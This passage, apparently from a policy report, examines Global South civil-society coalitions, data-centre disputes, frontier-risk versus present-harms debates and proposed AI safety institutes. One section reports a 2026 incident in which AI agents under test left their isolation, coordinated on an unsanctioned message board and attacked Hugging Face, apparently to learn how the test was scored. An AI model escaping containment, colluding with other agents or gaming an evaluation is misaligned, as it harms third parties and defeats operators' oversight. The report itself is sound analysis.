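Ramaphosa says South Africa hosts 70% of Africa's data centre capacity. In May the South African Human Rights Commission asked for evidence about the industry, and by September it had received more than 250 submissions, according to ABC News' *Civil rights groups urge a halt to South Africa data centers boom* (2026). One of the most disputed projects is a Cape Town centre for the American company Equinix, which would need an estimated 160 megawatts of electricity. The city nearly ran out of water in 2018. Local groups have gone to court over two proposed Equinix centres and want a national moratorium, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Cape Town Groups File Legal Challenge Against Equinix Data Centres*.

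The industry replies that South Africa now has spare power, that data centres do not cause shortages or push up prices, and that local ones use much less water than the global average. It has a point about electricity, since a 160-megawatt centre running at full power all year would use about 1.4 terawatt-hours, well under 1% of what the country generates. But that figure covers only one centre, and a national surplus does not help a household with no connection. The water claim is harder to check because, according to Pitso Tsibolane, an information systems lecturer at the University of Cape Town, operators don't have to disclose how much water, power or land they will use. He also argues that clear rules would not deter serious investors.

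Many of the government's critics also want investment. Foxglove (2026), a British legal campaign group, and South African organisations made a joint submission to the commission, asking for an independent panel to monitor data centres and for heavy fines and criminal prosecution for operators that break the law. Foxglove also quotes a local campaigner whose group's members queue for water and electricity: "We are not against development. We want investment and we want jobs." The campaigner objected that well-located land was going to data centres while poor people remained on the edges of the city, where apartheid had put them.

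South African groups working from outside also use official channels. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Labour Gets a Formal Seat on AI* that AI became a theme at a September summit of Nedlac, the statutory council where government, business, unions and community groups negotiate, giving organised labour a formal seat in the discussion. A union can raise working conditions at Nedlac and still support a protest outside, but smaller community groups may have to choose between the two because they have fewer people.

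### India's claim to lead the South

India's government presented the New Delhi summit as a chance to give the Global South a voice. AI Now objects that many Southern governments compete to offer foreign companies their people as customers and sources of data. India also exports software platforms to other Southern countries, so it can be the stronger or the weaker party in an unequal relationship.

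The government describes its approach as a "third way" between the American and Chinese ones, built on public digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange. AI Now argues that these systems have not displaced the big companies or protected the poor. Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate India's open payment system, and software that decides who gets welfare has shut people out. In its AI guidelines, the government also tells regulators to avoid compliance-heavy rules, roughly the opposite of what the Alliance wants.

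Amnesty complained that world leaders applauded India's technological progress while the summit "papered over" facial recognition and welfare exclusion. It argued that the summit's talk of sovereignty and "democratisation" encouraged a race for power and growth. The Forum invokes sovereignty when making demands of foreign companies, whereas Amnesty sees the term as an excuse for governments. Both readings can be right, depending on whether the government uses its new control to protect citizens or to monitor them.

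South Centre, an intergovernmental body, took a position closer to New Delhi's at the UN Dialogue. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the South. The five coalitions want governments to treat AI as a human rights issue, not only a development one, though a minister in a poor country could reasonably reply that access to clinics, jobs and electricity is also a right.

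### Whom the groups can speak for

The Forum and the Alliance write that anything less than their demands "will not do justice to the people of the South". A sceptic can ask who gave them the authority to speak for those people, since, unlike Ramaphosa and Narendra Modi, they do not hold elected office. Together they have at most 71 member organisations, fewer if some belong to both, while most of humanity lives in the South.

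Some of the coalitions' support comes from the Global North. The Forum includes allies there, according to APC, which is a member. The Global Digital Rights Coalition, which helped write the verdict on the Dialogue, also has members from both the Global Majority and the Global North (Global Partners Digital, 2026). The harshest critics of the New Delhi summit were AI Now, in New York, and Amnesty, in London. Their criticism draws on harms that Indians such as Masood had already taken to court, but an Indian minister could present it as foreign interference.

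Money from abroad creates a similar problem. CIPESA began in 2004 under a programme financed mainly by Britain's aid ministry, and Canada's International Development Research Centre has long supported Research ICT Africa. Donors evidently do not dictate everything, since few rich governments would choose to fund a campaign telling them to finance the South's computers and rewrite their trade rules. They probably have more influence over which groups survive and which subjects get a full-time researcher. Foreign money also gives hostile governments a way to act against these groups. Amnesty's Indian branch, for example, stopped work in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts.

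Language further limits who takes part. Writing UN submissions requires policy English and the ability to follow meetings in Geneva, and the staff who do it are usually educated professionals. The Forum translated an earlier call to action into Spanish, French, Portuguese, Korean and Bulgarian. That is more than many campaigns do, but none of these languages originated in Africa or South Asia. African groups faced the same limits when they wrote an open letter on AI to the African Union. Shilongo, writing with two of the groups, reports that women, young people, sexual minorities and French speakers signed, but that reaching communities without internet access would take more resources.

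Few people can speak from direct experience of the harm, so different groups invite the same ones. Kinyua has spoken to AI Now on behalf of data workers and was due to address the South African activists who criticised the draft AI policy. She leads a membership association, which gives her a clearer mandate than most policy experts have. But her Kenyan association cannot represent labellers in Colombia or the Philippines, who work under different laws.

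The coalitions admit much of this. The Forum lists communities harmed by AI's supply chains, Indigenous rights movements and labour movements among those missing from the debate. It wants travel money for under-represented groups and an official summary that records disagreements. The Alliance wants grassroots organisations and local language researchers included. Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026) makes meaningful participation by Southern groups one of its main recommendations, alongside red lines. Travel money would help, but it would not give affected people control over what a coalition says in their name. Members could vote on demands, or the coalitions could publish which groups disagreed.

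### More hopeful publics

It is harder to show that the coalitions represent public opinion, because many people in the South seem to like AI more than people in rich countries do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

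Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and much may have changed since. Online polls reach people who are more urban, educated and connected than their neighbours, and 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to the coalitions' own report. Neither the online panels nor the coalitions' delegations to Geneva are likely to include people like the woman who lost her rice because of a bad database match.

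Interviews by Popken and Raman, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggest that the optimism arises partly because some people in the South turn to language models where professional help is scarce. Someone with no lawyer compares the chatbot with having no advice at all, rather than with a solicitor, as someone in London might. Most interviewees had professional knowledge of the subject, so the interviews cannot show what the public thinks, but they are consistent with AI Now's observation that many in the South fear being left behind and have almost utopian hopes for AI.

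This should make the coalitions careful about urging precaution. If they delay a useful medical or legal tool, the people who lose most may be those they want to protect. Their case is stronger on specific harms, because people can like AI in general without accepting a false arrest or an inflated insurance premium. Few surveys cover these harms. Someone who trusts a chatbot to explain a lease may still want to know how often it gets the law wrong in her language, and the Alliance wants developers to publish that figure.

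Winning an election does not settle whether a government represents the public on these questions either. Voters can elect a president who promises growth without voting on a particular data centre or a classified camera contract, and a majority can approve of software that harms a minority. To show that Telangana's software confused two men with similar names, the groups need good evidence and permission from the people whose stories they tell, but they do not need to represent everyone. Whom they represent matters much more when they ask for a new world economic order, because the people they speak for may prefer a different future.

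## Whether frontier risk and present harms compete for attention

Some campaigners think the possibility of AI escaping human control already gets too much attention. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, published in 2024 by the international digital-rights group Access Now, lists talk of existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) among the threats to rights-based rules. The group argues that such talk draws public attention to speculative dangers, drains regulators' energy, and suits companies that would rather avoid strong rules.

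One of these charges can be true while the others are false, though people often treat them as the same. For example, a newspaper reader may worry about both rogue AI and false arrests, while a foundation funds only research on rogue AI.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of catastrophe distracts the public | People who read about catastrophe care less about present harms, or newspapers drop one subject for the other | Concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
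| It takes money and expert time | Funders, researchers or testers leave present harms for frontier risk | Frontier work draws on new money and new people |
| It shapes rules to suit large companies | Companies promote frontier rules and use them to delay or replace others | Frontier rules bind the companies, which resist them |

### Does fear of catastrophe make people care less?

The first claim is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate problems such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences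 in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only participants in the third experiment gave all three ratings.

Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. People in all groups thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

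One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

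The experiments are good evidence about what Americans say after reading a few headlines. The sample included 9,300 people in the United States, 1,500 in Britain and nobody in the Global South. Participants saw the headlines once, whereas real coverage goes on for years. People can also give every danger the highest rating, but they have limited time to divide among them.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that cites Hoes and Gilardi's study, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the study tested only the claim about public concern and did not look at budgets or laws. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

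Some people who want the public to worry about extinction complain that hardly anyone acts on the warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, campaigners against frontier risk need to talk about present harms to win an audience. But the campaigners might still choose harms that worry voters in rich countries and overlook those involving ration cards, which few of those voters have ever needed.

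### What newspapers print

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to identify and classify the negative effects mentioned in online news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They found such effects in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election deepfakes | 50.6% |
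| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abuse material, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

African outlets gave the most coverage of any region to societal risks (55.6%) and the least to existential risks. An article could count in more than one row.

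Given these figures, coverage of catastrophe is unlikely to have pushed much else out of the news. If every article on existential risk had been about something else, the other subjects would have gained only about seven percentage points in total. Present harms compete for coverage much more with one another than with existential risk. About a quarter of the articles covered economic risks such as job losses, and 18.5% covered deception and manipulation. An editor with space for one AI story is far more likely to drop a story about a cancelled ration card for one about a fake video of a politician than for one about human extinction.

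The sample includes only articles in English that were free to read, though, and none from Latin America. In a check of 1,060 items, GPT-4o put about 15% in a category that was plainly wrong. Allaham and colleagues also dropped six of their 12 categories because the model recognised them poorly. One of the six, "structure and power", is close to what the Southern coalitions complain about most.

The study also counts articles rather than measuring influence. Frontier risk may take up only 7% of the news but most of the agenda at a meeting of ministers, as it did at Bletchley Park. The organisers left bias to other bodies partly because room was limited, which is direct evidence that the topics competed for space, at least at that meeting.

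### Money, experts and safety tests

Total spending in each field would not settle the second claim. Suppose grants for frontier risk rise from $100 million to $200 million, and grants for present harms rise from $50 million to $60 million. If grants for present harms would otherwise have reached $80 million, a fifth of the new frontier money was diverted from them, even though both fields grew. Nobody can observe that $80 million, so researchers would have to follow individual funders and staff to find out what they gave up.

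The evidence that frontier risk and present harms compete for money is much weaker. Access Now describes the groups that focus on long-term risk as "billionaire-backed" and multiplying, but gives no figures. Funders of frontier-risk work have also tended to pass over Southern researchers who share their concerns. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) cites a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, which it calls by far the leading grant-maker in the field. Open Philanthropy preferred specialists in the US, the EU, the UK and China for its AI governance posts.

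Much of Africa has little official AI safety work that could lose staff to other priorities. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

The safety institutes' move from social harms to security threats is better evidence of diversion. Staff who spend a month testing whether a model can help make a pathogen cannot spend that month testing for bias. But few of them would otherwise have been checking welfare software in Telangana, which requires different skills and another government's cooperation. The move may also have had causes besides fear of extinction, since governments had other reasons to prefer "security", including rivalry with China.

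If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention as such talk faded from the summits in Paris and New Delhi. They received a little more, for example in the developers' promise on languages, but the summits focused mostly on investment and adoption. This suggests that investment and adoption compete with present harms for attention more than frontier risk does, though the evidence is weak because much else changed between 2023 and 2026, including the government in Washington. Access Now similarly warns that the understandable wish to share AI's benefits fairly also draws attention away from its harms.

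### Do frontier rules suit the companies?

Companies have lobbied against rules on present harms. Access Now describes a large industry push for exemptions from new AI laws, including calls to leave private companies out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty by default. But the arguments it mentions were about innovation and national competitiveness. Showing that companies also used catastrophic risk to weaken these rules would require evidence such as lobbyists offering to accept frontier rules in exchange for weaker rules on bias or privacy.

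Warnings from inside the industry have become much louder since then. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, heads of the companies called for a pause. If the leading companies helped write the terms, a pause could preserve their lead.

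The American group Fight for the Future, known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, shares that suspicion but does not conclude that the danger is invented. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says that people can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe that its technology is dangerous. Greer wants strict rules that hold companies to account for past harm and prevent future harm. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but outsiders with no stake in the industry had also begun to say that AI is dangerous.

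The frontier laws passed so far don't seem to favor the largest companies. New York's will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The law also leaves out most of the systems Southern groups complain about, because a Kenyan lender or an Indian records vendor is unlikely to be a large frontier developer. If a legislature passed this law and then considered AI dealt with, that would support part of the third claim, whatever the companies had intended.

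### Southern researchers who work on frontier risk

Some researchers in the South reject the idea that frontier risk is a Northern subject. Abungu and colleagues, who work with the ILINA Program, assume that highly capable AI that doesn't share human values could cause a global catastrophe. By "highly capable" they mean systems that outperform the best humans at advanced tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position. They argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could have more influence over whether this happens than most people assume.

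They describe four ways a Southern country could be involved in developing such a system. The first is by owning the hardware. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and a country with a powerful enough machine would decide who could train a model on it. The second is by hosting a data centre where a foreign company trains its model through cloud computing, which brings the company under local law. In the third, a developer releases a powerful model openly, and someone in a Southern country modifies it into something dangerous. The fourth is by supplying human feedback for training models, much of which comes from Southern data workers.

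The hardware route looks weak in 2026 because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. The open-model route looks strong because anyone can download such a model, and only the authorities where they live can easily stop them from misusing it. The data centre route is growing as countries like South Africa compete to host the centres, but that competition makes their governments reluctant to impose conditions.

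The feedback route would give Kenya's labour inspectors a role in frontier safety. But as with stricter labour rules, clients could take the work elsewhere unless other supplier countries set the same conditions.

Abungu and colleagues add a diplomatic argument. Southern countries have influenced international rules before, for example by insisting that public health come before patents. They have also slowed agreements, as when they argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hinder their growth. The researchers worry about what would follow if these governments came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. The New Delhi summit's enthusiasm for adoption came fairly close to that view.

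Abungu and Adan also helped write the African white paper with Segun. It covers both immediate risks and remote, potentially catastrophic ones, and warns that focusing on technical safety could lead governments to overlook AI's social and economic effects. Both researchers are best known for work on catastrophe, yet they have endorsed a mild version of the claim that frontier risk distracts from present harms, and they evidently don't see the two subjects as opposed.

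### Spending limited power where it can win

A campaigner in Nairobi could accept all of this and still decline to work on frontier risk. Her group may have six staff and no contact with anyone who trains frontier models. Groups like hers have won a ruling against facial recognition in Buenos Aires and got thousands of ration applications approved in Telangana, but no Southern group has stopped a laboratory from training a model. She also has clients who expect her to recover what they have already lost.

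The usual argument for prioritizing frontier risk is that a tiny chance of preventing an enormous disaster can be worth more than a good chance of preventing a small one, but this depends on how tiny the chance is. Suppose a campaigner can work on a lawsuit with a one in three chance of saving 300 lives or a treaty with a one in a million chance of preventing 100 million deaths. Either would save 100 lives on average. She has good reason to choose the lawsuit because she can estimate its chance from past cases, while the treaty's chance is a guess. If that chance is really one in a billion, the treaty work would save a tenth of a life on average.

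Her reasoning applies less well to governments. India takes part in every important negotiation on AI, and its diplomats can discuss loss of control without taking time from a ration case. A global catastrophe might also harm poor countries most, giving their foreign ministries a reason to take part.

Groups can also support demands about frontier AI risk without giving up their own work. Media Rights Agenda, which defends press freedom in Nigeria, joined more than 200 prominent people and organisations in September 2025 in calling for a binding international agreement on AI's dangers, according to its *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. A year later it signed a call for a moratorium on frontier AI. Signing a letter takes little time, but a group faces a real trade-off when it has to assign a full-time researcher to one subject or the other.

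### The attacks of 2026

The argument about present and future harm changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

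This was a frontier risk of the kind Bletchley's organisers had in mind, with capable systems acting outside their operators' control. It was also a present harm, since it had a real victim. In September, the lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI responded with *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which warned that essential systems are at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep their models from "going rogue". Nobody can now dismiss loss of control as science fiction, as Access Now did when it wrote of "science fiction risks that will never materialize". But agents cheating on a test is far from a catastrophe, and the incident does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

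The autumn's cyberattacks also blurred the line between frontier risk and present harms, because people launched them, often with models well behind the frontier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). AI probably played a part in many of these breaches.

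At Bletchley, governments treated AI-assisted cyberattack as a danger from the most advanced models, but three years later it had become an everyday crime. Other capabilities may also spread from a few laboratories to free software. Groups that deal only with present harms would then start work on each danger after it had spread, when it is hardest to control.

The British agency also said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Orembo's point about institutions applies here, because a London bank has a security team, while a district hospital in Kenya may have one technician and old software. The same attack tool would probably do more damage at the hospital. However, the figures come from Britain and Japan and do not measure how badly the wave of attacks hit Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

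### "Reinforce, rather than displace"

Civil-society groups responded to these events in two ways. On 29 September 2026, Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* announced the statement that Media Rights Agenda signed. Its signatories want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI until companies and governments meet five conditions. The full text in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) lists existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs.

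The conditions are just as mixed. One would prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. Another would make companies and their executives liable for harm anywhere in the supply chain, which could help data workers. But the halt itself would apply only to frontier models, so India could keep using Samagra Vedika and Kenya's health insurer could keep using its regression.

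The other response came from MAP-AI, the initiative that brings companies and civil society together. It published an open letter on 2 October with 80 endorsers, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*. The endorsers welcome the growing concern about AI's risks, including from company leaders and employees, but insist that it should "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to harms that researchers and campaigners have documented for years. Their examples include biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers, surveillance, environmental damage and unlawful military uses.

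They want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and not to use urgency as an excuse to leave people out of the process. They reject a single comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator in favor of several overlapping initiatives. The moratorium's supporters want governments to start negotiating a binding international agreement, so the two groups disagree about policy as well as emphasis.

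Alarm about frontier models would reinforce work on present harms if it produced powers that could also be used against those harms, though this is harder to do than to write. The best candidate is independent oversight. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the MAP-AI letter with three others and found that all four call for independent oversight. One was the statement by company employees, which by then had 1,386 signatures. The other two, from an association of evaluators and from researchers at two American think tanks, concern outside testing of AI systems.

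The letters had few signatories in common, which Pielemeier sees as a serious lack of coordination. He directs the organisation that co-leads MAP-AI, so he has an interest in more joint work. But the small overlap also means that people who worry about different harms reached a similar demand separately, which is better evidence of agreement than a joint letter signed out of politeness.

The demand means different things in different letters, though. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's models could test them for both cyber capabilities and failures in Hausa, but could not use that access to see the records of a ministry in Hyderabad. Oversight of frontier developers could therefore support work on languages and data workers fairly directly, but would do much less about welfare decisions and police cameras.

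### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of *AI Safety for Everyone*, offers a way to connect frontier risk and present harms in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper distinguishes decisive risk, where catastrophe happens abruptly, as when a superintelligent system seizes control, from accumulative risk, where many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

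For example, years of fraud might make people stop trusting digital payments, while surveillance weakens the opposition and fake videos discredit elections. If a cyberattack then cut the power for a month, these harms together might destroy the country, though none of them would alone.

Damage does not add up automatically, because societies also repair it. Suppose AI causes *h* units of new damage a year, and institutions repair a fraction *r* of the existing damage:

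damage next year = (1 − *r*) × damage this year + *h*

Total damage levels off at *h* ÷ *r*. Suppose damage starts at zero and *h* is 2. If institutions repair 20% a year, the total never goes above 10. If they repair only 10%, it approaches 20. If a society can't survive a serious shock once damage passes 15, the society with the slower repair rate reaches that point in its fourteenth year and the other never does, although AI harms both equally.

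Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and real harms also make one another worse. But the example shows that slow repair can matter as much as the harm itself. Courts, auditors, journalists and appeal bodies do this repair, and Orembo worries that these institutions are weak. Kasirzadeh's argument does connect the two agendas on this point, because it gives someone who cares only about preventing collapse a reason to support these institutions.

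The accumulative risk argument connects some harms to catastrophe much better than others. Surveillance, election manipulation and insecure computer systems can plausibly weaken a whole country, but Bismillah Bee's lost ration card and the trauma of 184 moderators in Nairobi cannot. Saying that every such case erodes trust a little only redescribes the harm in more alarming language. The loss of the card is serious because her family needed the food. Groups that relied only on accumulative risk would have to rank harms by their effect on stability, which would put some of their best-documented cases near the bottom.

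The argument is also more convincing about countries than about humanity. Online hatred allegedly contributed to killings during the war in Tigray, while life in the rest of the world continued. The collapse of the Ethiopian state would be a catastrophe for people there, but it would not count as an existential risk in the usual sense.

Researchers could test part of the theory by comparing how quickly similar districts recover from the same shock, such as a flood or a failure of mobile payments, when some have previously suffered more fraud, surveillance or wrongful exclusion than others. If the worse-affected districts recovered at least as quickly, it would be hard to argue that those harms are steps towards collapse, though they would be just as harmful to the people who suffered them.

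## Institutions meant to cover both kinds of risk

Countries with few people who can test AI systems have a practical reason to put all their testers in one institution. The same engineers could check whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks and whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa. Several Southern organisations have proposed institutions that would cover both kinds of risk, and a few have started to build them.

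### The five-point plan for Africa

Segun and colleagues make the most detailed proposal in their African white paper. They start from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 41 African countries and found it in 11, or 26.8%. A single government policy, government action or non-government project was enough, so a country could count even if its government had done nothing. Only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence, and these included a passage in a digital master plan about the need for a future AI strategy.

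Those data end in November 2023. The index's 2026 edition found new safety measures in Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). But fully binding rules covered 4.68% of the African indicators, and 79.5% had no legal framework.

The white paper's plan has five parts. Governments would base AI policy on human rights and give priority to the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects. An African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models, study risks and advise on policy. Schools, universities and free online courses would teach people about AI and its dangers. An early-warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. The African Union (AU) would hold an annual forum for its 55 member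 states, which would publish a yearly report on safety and security and bargain collectively with technology companies.

Only the institute would deal directly with frontier models. Segun and colleagues want it to obtain enough computing power to run automated tests on them, which is difficult now because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. One heading in the white paper mentions "loss of control", but the text under it is about military drones, arms trafficking and terrorist groups. The plan therefore treats frontier risk mainly as misuse by people.

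The early-warning system could itself cause harm. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for "incendiary narratives" and help communities, journalists and the authorities respond. Some governments would call their critics incendiary. The plan's commitment to human rights should rule out using the system against them, but the plan does not specify who would decide which messages count as incendiary or whether the system could read private ones.

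### Who would run an African institute

Orembo also wants a regional institute, operating through the AU, because she doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own. It would mainly produce evidence about how AI systems behave in African languages and institutions. *Priorities for Africa*, published by the think tank Stimson Center, recommends national oversight bodies instead. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since a regional institute could find that an AI system wrongly denies people welfare, but only a national authority could make the ministry stop using it.

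An AU institute would answer to governments, including some that have bought the surveillance systems that rights groups oppose. It would probably find a member state's police cameras much harder to criticise than an American chatbot. Orembo wants civil society to be integral to the institute because local groups often encounter harms first. These groups would also need a guarantee that the institute could publish its findings without the approval of the government concerned.

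The AU already treats AI partly as a security matter. In April 2026 its Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The closest thing to an African institute so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town launched in November 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund it. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes its two subjects as making systems reliable and defending them against attack. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), a major part of the hub's work so far has been working with community organisations to compile a register of AI-related harms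 to women and girls. The register is useful work on present harms, but it is very different from testing frontier models.

### Kenya's seat and India's institute

Kenya is the only African country among the ten members of the international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network announced its first guide for outside evaluators, along with papers by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper discusses testing a whole system in realistic conditions as well as the model inside it, which brings the network closer to addressing what Orembo calls deployment risk.

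Membership gives Kenya access to these methods and a say in them, but not necessarily access to the models. The institutes get that access through voluntary arrangements with companies. Kenya's Communications Authority runs a sandbox for supervising new AI applications, but Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026), so a Kenyan testing body might have to take money from the companies it tests.

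India's government says it already has an AI safety institute. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) describes it as a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement that connects universities, companies and public bodies, with tools and frameworks in development. Yet on 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. The disagreement is probably about what counts as an institute, since an organisation can connect experts without employing many testers. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) praise India's guidelines but say the country still needs people whose main job is to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems.

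The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about 10,300 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports spending of 19 crore in 2024–25, a revised estimate of 800 crore for 2025–26 and a budget of 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Together, these three years account for about 18% of the programme's total. More than 85% of the computing subsidies paid so far went to developing Indian generative models. These figures do not show the institute's share, but they suggest that India gives building models much higher priority than testing them.

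### A network without a laboratory

Another approach starts with civil society. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Digital Futures Lab and four partners launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The programme listed it under its earlier name, the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The new name dropped the word "safety", as did the summit declaration. Digital Futures Lab's founder, Urvashi Aneja, said many Southern countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Civil-society groups could fill the gap with evidence from places where people use the systems.

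The network has 15 member organisations and five main projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for public purchasing, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers. None deals with weapons or loss of control. The purchasing guidelines may prove the most powerful, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails a test even if no law requires the test.

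Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at IIT Madras is a founding partner, warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete. Plans for conferences in Africa overlap in a similar way. The AU's AI strategy and the white paper both call for a yearly meeting on AI safety, and Science Africa reports that a new institute in Nairobi also plans one.

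The network's most important publication will be the Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to release before the Geneva summit in June 2027. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says the report will examine how AI is spreading, classify harms that depend on local context, and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. Its title invites comparison with the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems. If the new report covers only deployment risk, ministers will get two reports that treat deployment risk separately from the risks of the most capable systems, a division Southern groups complain about. A chapter on how cyberattacks affect hospitals with little security would help connect the two reports.

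| Body | Mandate | Money | Access to models | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute, as Segun and colleagues propose it | Test local models, study large-scale risks, advise governments | No budget in the plan | Still to negotiate | None yet |
| Orembo's regional institute | Produce safety evidence from African settings | No budget in the proposal | Still to negotiate | None yet |
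| African Hub | Research and training on safety and security | Canadian and British grants | Unclear | Work on a register of gendered harms |
| Kenya in the international network | Share and improve testing methods | Research in Kenya relies mostly on foreign money | Voluntary, company by company | Took part in the multilingual joint test |
| India's institute | Testing, standards and evaluation | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Partly dependent on Washington | Tools in development |
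| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Evaluate real-world effects and campaign together | Unclear, though Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure | Developers' voluntary promises | Five projects and a report due in 2027 |

None of these bodies appears to have a legal right to demand a company's model or a ministry's software. Without that right, their mandates matter less than whether companies and ministries cooperate.

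### What the red lines include

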